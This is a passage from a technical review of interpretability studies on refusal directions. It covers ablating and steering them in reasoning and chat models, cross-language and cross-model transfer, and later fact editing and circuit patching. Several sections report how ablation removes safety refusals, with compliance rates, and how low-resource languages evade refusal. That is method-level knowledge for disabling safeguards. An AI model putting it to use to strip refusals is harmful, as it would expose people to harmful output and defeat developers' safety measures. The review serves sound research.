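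When Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning, steering produced 70% compliance. They conclude that the original reasoning counteracts steering. However, they don't report compliance with both reasoning and steering removed, so removing the reasoning might account for some of the 70%. The comparison between 39% and 94% supports their conclusion better, because both runs included reasoning.

Results also depend on whether the benchmark scores the reasoning or only the answer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the unmodified model, in its reasoning, lists ways to break into an official's email account and then refuses in its answer. A benchmark that scores only the answer counts this as a refusal, even though anyone who can read the reasoning has the list.

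### Ablation in four reasoning models

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* computes two directions for each model. For the end-of-prompt direction, the paper compares prompts the model nearly always refused with prompts it nearly always answered, averaging activations over the template tokens between the request and the reasoning. For the reasoning direction, the paper compares chains of thought that always led to refusal with ones that always led to compliance, averaging over every token of the reasoning. All the prompts were harmful or borderline, so these contrasts probably mix harm with refusal less than a comparison with Alpaca does.

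They then ablated each direction at every layer and token while the model wrote new reasoning and a new answer. The table gives the refusal rates on 487 held-out prompts:

| Model | Unmodified | End-of-prompt direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
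| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These rates appear to count a prompt as refused if its average StrongREJECT score, over up to 25 answers, is below 0.4. Unfinished outputs score 0. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised the share of GPT-OSS's outputs that were unfinished from 2.4% to 39.9%. Some of its reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The average score on these prompts was 0.562, so the finished answers must have averaged about 0.94. A prompt with 10 unfinished outputs and 15 answers scoring 0.94 averages 0.56 and does not count as refused. A refusal rate of 7.0% therefore doesn't mean that the model complied in 93% of its outputs.

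On the 24 prompts, ablating the reasoning direction in the Llama distillation gave an average score of 0.888, while ablating the end-of-prompt direction gave only 0.294. The larger set obscures this difference. Yet Yang and colleagues reached 94% compliance on the same model with a direction from the end of the prompt. They subtracted the direction instead of ablating it, computed it from a contrast with harmless requests, and used other test prompts and another scorer. Any of these choices could have affected the result, so the phrase "the end-of-prompt direction" does not fully identify an intervention.

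Ablating the reasoning direction also harmed performance on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value, a much larger drop than Arditi and colleagues found in models that answer directly. The tests did not cover ablating the end-of-prompt direction, which had caused far more unfinished outputs in GPT-OSS.

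### The opposite result on GPT-OSS-20B

Reblitz-Richardson also ablated refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B and concluded that no single direction removes refusal. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction turned 4% of held-out refusals into coherent compliance, and ablating a direction from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, and a coherence filter excluded those cases.

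A coherence filter discards garbled text before anyone counts successes, and how it is applied can greatly change the result. Suppose an ablation produces 12 refusals, 28 coherent harmful answers and 60 garbled outputs. The refusal rate is 12%, which suggests that the ablation removed 88% of refusals. Harmful compliance is 28% of all outputs but 70% of those that pass the filter.

The two studies compare as follows:

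| Step | Study with a large drop in refusal | Study with almost no coherent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 487 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks | Refused requests from varied categories, number not given |
| Source of the directions | End-of-prompt tokens, or all reasoning tokens | End of the prompt, last reasoning token, or average over the reasoning |
| Layer that supplied the direction | 15 for the end of the prompt, 19 for the reasoning | Not given |
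| Edit | Full ablation at every layer and token | Layers and strength not given |
| Scorer | StrongREJECT, applied to the answer only | Not given |
| Unfinished outputs | Kept, with a score of 0 | Not given |
| Garbled outputs | No separate filter when scoring | Excluded, by a rule that the paper does not describe |

Garbled text alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because StrongREJECT should give pure noise a score of 0. After ablation of the end-of-prompt direction, 93% of prompts had an average score of at least 0.4. No answer can score above 1, so at least 40% of the answers to each of those prompts must have scored above 0. If every prompt had the same number of answers, at least 37% of all answers scored above 0. The other study found coherent compliance in only 4% of cases.

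The judge could still account for part of the gap. Its instructions were to ignore irrelevant text and to give the higher score when unsure, so an answer with usable harmful steps followed by nonsense could score well and still fail a coherence filter. The judge also never saw the reasoning, which a filter might have examined. The researchers used an unmodified GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and compared it with GPT-4o-mini on 200 outputs, apparently all from unmodified models. They did not report how well it scores the damaged text that ablation can produce.

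Borderline prompts can't explain the gap by themselves either. They make up about a quarter of the larger dataset. If ablation had ended every refusal in that quarter but only 4% of the others, GPT-OSS would still have refused about 65% of the prompts.

A difference in how the weights were edited seems a more promising explanation. In the three models that answer directly, Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of only one layer. If the GPT-OSS test used the same method, later layers could have restored the signal, whereas ablation at every layer would have kept removing it. GPT-OSS also has 32 small networks, called experts, in each layer, and uses four of them for each token. The researchers who found the large drop edited every expert's weights separately. Any experts that an edit missed could still have written along the direction.

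The choice of layer might matter just as much. For the large drop, the researchers tried many layers on a small part of the test set and kept the one that gave the most harmful compliance while leaving most outputs complete and coherent. Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for other measurements on GPT-OSS, but does not say which layer the ablated directions came from. If that layer was unsuitable, the ablation could easily have failed for that reason.

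Small differences in method could have large effects in GPT-OSS. When Reblitz-Richardson varied the severity of requests, only 5.6% of the harmful ones had intermediate refusal rates, so the model switches abruptly between answering and refusing. An edit that weakens the tendency to refuse might change almost no answers until it crosses a threshold, and then change most of them.

In a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the refusal direction also appears to be an unreliable way to control behavior. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found that, of three directions, the refusal direction separated the data best but was "causally brittle" when used for steering. Because this result comes from steering, it does not show what ablation would do in the 20-billion-parameter model.

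### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The published descriptions are not enough to tell whether the edit, the direction or the scoring caused the difference. Both projects have released code, so an easy first step would be to generate outputs with each method and score all of them with both scoring methods. If the two sets of outputs received similar scores under the same scorer, the disagreement would mostly come from how the outputs were labeled.

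A researcher could ablate the directions from both studies on the same set of requests, once in a single layer and once in every layer. Every run should use the same token limit, and random directions should serve as controls. People who don't know which edit produced an output would label it as a refusal, coherent harmful compliance, another coherent answer, or garbled or unfinished text. They would label the reasoning and the answer separately and report each category as a share of all outputs.

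If a direction produced coherent compliance only when ablated in every layer, the number of layers edited would explain the gap. If the two end-of-prompt directions behaved differently under the same edit, the cause would be how the researchers computed them.

Even if all three of Reblitz-Richardson's directions failed again, another single direction might still work in GPT-OSS-20B, and ruling that out would take a much broader search. A small test could also miss a direction that works only occasionally. If the direction from the last reasoning token had failed on all 20 requests in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 15%, or about 3% if it had failed on all 100.

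## Refusal steering tested on other benchmarks, languages and model families

Two studies of GPT-OSS-20B reached opposite results, but some refusal results have held even across languages and models. Researchers have stopped refusals in Thai and Arabic with a direction computed from English prompts, and have steered one model with a direction assembled from four other models. These experiments test the control claim because they check how far an effect extends beyond the setting where it was first found.

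### The same requests in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate the kinds of prompts Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages. Their test set has 572 harmful requests in each language, including English. They selected directions in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues, but with a separate list of refusal-opening tokens for each language. They translated the outputs back into English and scored them with WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. "Compliance" here means any output that WildGuard did not label a refusal, including confused or harmless answers.

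Without any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the requests in English, 56.6% in Yoruba, and at most 7.9% in each of the other languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the requests in Yoruba.

Ablating the refusal direction computed from English prompts raised compliance substantially in every language tested, across models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma 2 families. Wang and colleagues then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three of the models. Ablating any of these raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher in all the languages the models normally handle safely. In Gemma, it also raised compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to over 90%.

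Ablation also removes refusals in Thai, so it is unlikely to work merely by blocking certain English openings. That was a possibility because Arditi and colleagues chose directions by their effect on the first token of an English answer. However, the requests are translations of the same direct prompts, so the result provides little evidence about other topics or framings.

Yoruba was also an exception when Wang and colleagues added the English direction. In Gemma, compliance fell to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. They suggest that models are easier to jailbreak in other languages because their activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly than in English. Their measurements only partly support this. On the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tighter, more distinct clusters, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22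 in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of the German requests.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three languages with little training data. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after ablating a direction computed from each language.

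| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, since the model complied with most of them anyway. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the possible increase each ablation achieved:

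$$\frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, this is $(0.977 - 0.879)/(1 - 0.879)$, or about 0.81. The Tajik direction scores zero on Tajik requests. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir requests because ablating it made the model refuse more often.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase. In English, it produced 30% of the possible increase.

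The failures also do not show that Bashkir refusals use a separate mechanism, because the Bashkir direction may be poorly estimated. The model complies with 88% of harmful Bashkir requests, which leaves few clear refusals from which to compute a direction. Ablating the English direction removes most of the refusals that do occur in Bashkir. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in both languages when the signal is strong enough.

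The *Minionese* benchmark may explain why that signal is normally missing. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages, including English, and paired each with a harmless counterpart. They made four versions of every prompt: a plain translation, one translated back and forth, one with only the harmful phrase replaced by foreign words, and one rewritten in a different script. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

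With plain translation, Llama complied with about 8% of requests in high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but with 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Aya complied with 14% of the requests in ordinary Korean and 98% when the Korean was in Latin letters, so grouping prompts by language alone would not be enough to predict a refusal rate on new prompts.

Ifebi and colleagues also searched for up to five perpendicular directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. Only the first worked across languages. In Qwen, the average gap along this direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages, though it nearly vanished in Swahili and the five lowest-resource languages. The search rewarded separation in the other languages as well as in English, so the first direction's success is not a clean test of transfer. It is more informative that the other four directions failed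 despite that reward.

For languages with moderate amounts of training data, a classifier could usually detect harm from the activations even when the model complied with a harmful request. Ifebi and colleagues propose that this harm signal contributes too little along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier was close to chance in late layers, which suggests that the model fails earlier, at representing harm. Ifebi and colleagues ran no ablation or steering experiments and describe their evidence as correlational.

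### A direction assembled from four other models

Transfer between models is harder because a vector from one model has no meaning in another. The vectors may not even contain the same count of numbers, with 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B and 5,120 in Phi-4. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) addresses this by describing every direction in relation to the same 300 prompts, called anchors.

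They first compute a refusal direction in each source model by difference in means, from 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. They also run each model on the anchors, subtract the average anchor activation and scale each result to length one. If $\hat{a}_i$ is the result for anchor $i$ and $v$ is the refusal direction, also of length one, then $\hat{a}_i^{\top} v$ is their cosine similarity. Every model now has a list of 300 similarities, and lists from different models can be averaged. With $c_i$ for the average similarity to anchor $i$, the direction for a new model is

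$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{300} c_i\,\hat{a}_i^{\text{new}}$$

where $\hat{a}_i^{\text{new}}$ comes from the new model's own activations. Kim and Han scale this direction to length one and add a multiple of it at a single layer.

Suppose the only anchors were a request for bomb instructions, a film review and a sum, with average similarities of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. The new direction would be 0.6 times the new model's activation for the bomb request, minus 0.2 times its activation for the review, minus 0.4 times its activation for the sum. This is very close to a difference in means, except that the source models determine which prompts count as harmful and by how much. The method therefore transfers a weighting of prompts and applies it to the new model's own activations. Of the 300 anchors, 80 came from safety datasets, so the method had plenty of relevant prompts to weight.

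In the main test, Kim and Han built a direction for Mistral 7B from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models. They used no labelled refusal prompts from Mistral to build it, although they seem to have used Mistral's labelled directions when choosing the layer. That probably made little difference, since they chose the middle layer, which is an obvious default.

| Benchmark and vector | Strength −5 | Unsteered | Strength +3 | Strength +5 | Change from −5 to +5 |
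|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JailbreakBench, transferred | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.65 | +0.43 |
| JailbreakBench, Mistral's own | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.54 | +0.44 |
| JailbreakBench, random | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.47 | +0.07 |
| XSTest, transferred | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.46 |
| XSTest, Mistral's own | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.55 |
| XSTest, random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | +0.02 |

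The changes of 0.43 and 0.46 across the full range of steering strengths are far larger than those for the random vector, and on JailbreakBench the transferred direction did about as well as Mistral's own. But comparing the two ends of the range overstates the transferred direction's advantage on JailbreakBench, because the random vector raised the score at both ends and subtracting one from the other hides most of its effect. Relative to the unsteered model, the transferred direction raised the score by 0.32 and the random vector by 0.14. At strength +3, their scores were only 0.04 apart.

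Another limitation is that Kim and Han's scores measure the share of outputs that Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier, labels safe, rather than the share that are refusals. Refusals, harmless answers and most garbled text all count the same. This matters particularly for XSTest, because more than half of its 450 prompts are safe. A model that refused every prompt would score 1.00, and so would a model that refused only the unsafe prompts and answered the rest properly. Kim and Han do not say whether the steering runs included the safe prompts. Either way, the score of 1.00 cannot show that steering made Mistral better at distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones.

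Steering at these strengths may well garble the text. A random vector cut Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 64% to 14% at strength +5 and to 15% at −5. Such damage could raise the share of outputs labelled safe without causing any refusals.

That explanation does not easily account for the results of subtracting the vectors. Subtracting the transferred vector lowered the XSTest score from 0.86 to 0.54, so Mistral produced many more outputs that the classifier labelled unsafe. Subtracting the random vector left the score at 0.86. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that the transferred direction has a specific effect on safety behaviour.

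The evidence for transfer between families is narrow, because Kim and Han report steering results only for Mistral. Their comparison of refusal directions through the anchors found similarities of 0.87 to 0.94 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.23 to 0.30 between those models and Gemma, so steering Gemma would be a much harder test of transfer than steering Mistral.

### Stress tests at a fixed strength

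A dependable control handle should also keep working when the prompt changes and nobody readjusts the steering. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested this by choosing a steering strength on calibration data and then keeping it fixed. They used multiple-choice questions on eight behaviours, including refusal. One of their methods was the contrastive activation addition that Rimsky and colleagues had developed. For that method, these are the average probabilities of the refusing option:

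| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with a role prompt | Steered, with a conflicting instruction | Steered, question in Base64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The role prompt described the question as part of an official evaluation, and the conflicting instruction told the model to always side with humans over other AI systems. Base64 encoding, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, brought every score close to 0.5, the chance level for two options.

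Ding and colleagues interpret the drop in score as evidence that steering is brittle, but a model that cannot decode the question would also score about 0.5, with or without steering. Their robustness measure divides the steered score on altered prompts by the steered score on ordinary prompts, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Measuring the steering effect would require subtracting the unsteered score on the same altered prompts.

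For refusal, Ding and colleagues also report the benchmark's pass or fail verdicts for two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the test of control on ordinary prompts. To pass, steering had to raise the probability of the refusing option by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, and meet other conditions. Llama-2 7B failed partly because its increase was only 0.12, so some of these failures depend on the thresholds Ding and colleagues chose.

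Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test, which requires the worst score under stress to be at least 80% of the ordinary steered score. Its worst score was 0.48, and it passed because its ordinary score was only 0.58. Llama-2 7B had a higher worst score, 0.51, but failed because its ordinary score was 0.77.

Steering refusal can damage unrelated abilities. One method, which derives its vector from a classifier trained on the activations, lowered Llama-2 7B's average score on four general benchmarks by about 11 percentage points. Contrastive activation addition produced the same refusal score, 0.77, but raised the benchmark average by 1.5 points.

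### Predicting when steering will work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests contrastive activation addition on 36 other behaviours in Llama-2 7B, using 250 pairs of training examples and 500 test questions for each behaviour. The steering vector is the average of the activation differences between the two examples in each pair. Steering was stronger, and moved fewer answers the wrong way, for behaviours where the individual differences were close in direction to that average.

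How well the vector separated the two kinds of training example also predicted success. The study measures this with

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the steering vector and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Adding the same vector to every activation is then a poor match for how individual examples differ.

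These behaviours concern personality and attitudes, and the results are correlations in a single model. But Ivanova's data on harmful requests show a similar pattern. English had a silhouette score of 0.356, and its direction produced 99.8% compliance with English requests. The corresponding figures were 0.169 and 93.2% for Belarusian, 0.065 and 33.2% for Tajik, and 0.046 and 5.9% for Bashkir. Four languages are too few to establish a rule, but a researcher could measure separation in a new language and predict whether its direction will work before ablating anything.

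### Why many models might share a control handle

Successful transfer strengthens the control claim by showing that an intervention works under more conditions. It also makes it less likely that the original effect came from a peculiarity of one benchmark's wording or one list of refusal phrases. For direct requests in widely used languages, refusal steering is now known to work under a broad range of conditions.

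Success across model families adds less to the mediator claim. Developers train these models on much of the same web text and on similar examples of refusals, so success in four families is not four independent confirmations. Suppose every model learns a feature for crime-related subjects because such subjects are common in its training data. A harmful-minus-harmless contrast would find that feature in each model, and steering strongly enough along it might cause refusal in all of them, even if ordinary refusals depended on something else.

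Sharing a handle across languages within one model has a similar limitation, since different languages could reach a common late stage in different ways.

The translated datasets allow a more direct test. A researcher could take a request that Qwen refuses in English but answers in Tajik, measure the component along the English refusal direction at the template tokens in the English run, and patch it into the Tajik run at the same tokens. If the model then refused, the low component in the Tajik run would probably be the reason it had complied. Patching the Tajik value into the English run should make the model answer. Random directions would serve as controls. Repeating the test in a Gemma model would show whether this kind of direction mediates refusal in both families, as well as being usable to steer it.

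## Fact editing, subspace patching and circuits: tests outside safety

Nobody knows the mechanism of refusal in a large chat model, so it is hard to check how often a successful intervention leads researchers to the wrong one. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers studied simpler tasks, such as recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle or working out which of two people received a bottle of milk. On these tasks, they could compare the places where an intervention worked with other evidence about where the computation happens. They mostly used GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-2 Small (124 million), which are small by current standards, but later studies extended some of this work to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

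### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the layers in which a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt but restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

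$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 0.5, their tracing effect would be $(0.5 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001)$, or about 0.54.

Averaged over many facts, the MLPs with the largest effects were in fairly early layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of a single MLP in that range, by default the one in layer 6 of GPT-J. An edit might make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Such edits work very well, but their success does not by itself show that layer 6 stores the fact.

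Hase and colleagues tested this conclusion one fact at a time. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect in nine layers, edited each layer in turn, and scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best on facts that tracing places in the edited layer. But at layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

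These percentages partly reflect a ceiling. Edits achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The ceiling is also the best reason not to treat a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored, because an edit that works at almost every layer would work at layer 6 whether or not the fact was stored there.

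Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that more closely resemble tracing, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left far more room for tracing to help, but tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. It helped most with the noisy prompts, where editing uses the same input as tracing. Tracing was of almost no use for predicting where to erase a fact, which is the task most similar to ablating a refusal direction.

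Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage. They don't reject causal tracing. It is meant to find where a model carries information in an ordinary run, which can differ from where an edit would best alter the output.

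### Truthfulness edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how a comparison with random locations can fail to solve this problem. Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment that made Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original experimenters had picked the heads whose outputs best allowed a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Editing these heads worked much better than making the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), a result that many researchers would have accepted without further tests.

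But the method computes each vector from the same activations it uses to pick heads. At a head where the activations for true and false answers look alike, the vector is mostly noise, so the edit has little chance of working. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, the random sets were often as effective as the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention outputs of the whole model. They then trained a separate edit for each of 24 random heads. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and the classifier had not done well on any of those five heads.

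Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behaviour. The original 16 heads may still matter, because training can create a behaviour in a place that normally has nothing to do with it, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the experiment undermines the use of unoptimised alternatives as a control. Testing a random direction can likewise rule out that any disturbance of the same size would stop refusal, but it is a weak comparison for a vector that researchers selected for its effect. Many alternatives also work when a search optimises them, as the refusal cones show.

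### How a patch can use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified one way for an intervention to succeed in the wrong place. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from run A into run B gives

$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v^{\top}x_A - v^{\top}x_B\big)\,v$$

Suppose some part of a model holds two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would change the answer if it were nonzero. The activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ for A and $(-1, 0)$ for B, and neither number influences the answer in ordinary runs.

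| What the researcher patches from A into B | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | None |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The component along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | The answer changes |

A's component along the diagonal is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and B's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. The first number makes the two prompts differ along $v$, and the second lets a change along $v$ affect the output. A researcher would see the patch transfer A's answer to B and might conclude that the model represents the type of prompt along the diagonal and uses it to answer.

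Patching one component of an activation can create a combination of values that no prompt produces, unlike patching the whole activation. Directional ablation can do the same. For example, removing the diagonal component from $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which makes the second number nonzero and may change the answer.

### The indirect object circuit

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt says that Mary and John visited a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had proposed a circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). In their account, some attention heads detect the repeated name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then write a signal to the residual stream about whether that name came first or second.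 Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use the signal to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a single direction that carried the position signal. They patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. They ran one search inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model's average preference for the correct name has disappeared, and a higher figure means it has reversed.

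| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP results match the two-number example. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, while patching one direction removed nearly half of it. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions cannot affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect vanished.

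In the residual stream, by contrast, patching either the whole activation or the single direction reversed the model's preference. Most of the direction's effect remained after a similar decomposition, at 127.5%. These patching results agree with the circuit study's earlier finding about where the signal travels, so the direction is a good candidate for a mediator.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion. That is somewhat reassuring for refusal research, which takes most of its directions from the residual stream. But researchers who ablate a refusal direction rarely have an independently established circuit to compare it with.

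The same idea may explain the results on fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit could therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### A reply from the inventors of the search method

The group that developed distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions, disputes the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object that the MLP direction never worked well enough to mislead anyone. It switched at most 4.2% of answers, whereas GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right, and their own studies have reached about 85% on a comparable measure. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

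Makelov and colleagues defended their main measure by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter a great deal without switching any answers by itself. The stricter measure would have prevented a mistake here, since few researchers would have claimed a mechanism from 4.2%. But it doesn't explain why patching part of the MLP had so much more effect than patching all of it.

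Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Patching the third number, which normally carries the signal, changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers changes the hidden numbers to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. The test should accept the third number and reject the diagonal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third direction that cannot affect the output, the patch produced only 1.8, so the test seemed to reject the direction that carries the signal.

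This result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues patched with the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Rescaling removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy worse.

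The rescaled test still has a problem because the diagonal passes it too. The toy network has only one output number, so every direction that affects the output leaves a remainder along the same line. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions in the toy network artificial, because rotating the coordinates swaps their roles.

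A disagreement about what counts as part of a mechanism underlies the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues point out that activations normally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so almost any useful direction will include some of this variation. They see the MLP result as a discovery about the network's latent structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the MLP as containing two signals that normally cancel, with the patch disturbing only one of them. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

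Wu and colleagues are right that nothing here is an illusion if the question is what the network can be made to do. But the mediator claim is about what the network does in ordinary runs, and the result most relevant to that claim is that replacing the MLP's entire activation did not push the model towards the wrong name. Lin and Liu cite the episode as an example of an assumption that came to light only after the original circuit study. They read ten interpretability papers closely and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

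### Circuits that transfer in one direction

Even a circuit that correctly describes how a model handles one set of sentences may not apply to another. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They run the model on a prompt but replace every signal outside the circuit with its value from a contrasting prompt, such as one in which a third name replaces the repeated "John". If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer, then

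$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}$$

Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.5 points, the contrasting prompt reduces this to 0, and the circuit alone gives 2.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5, or 0.8.

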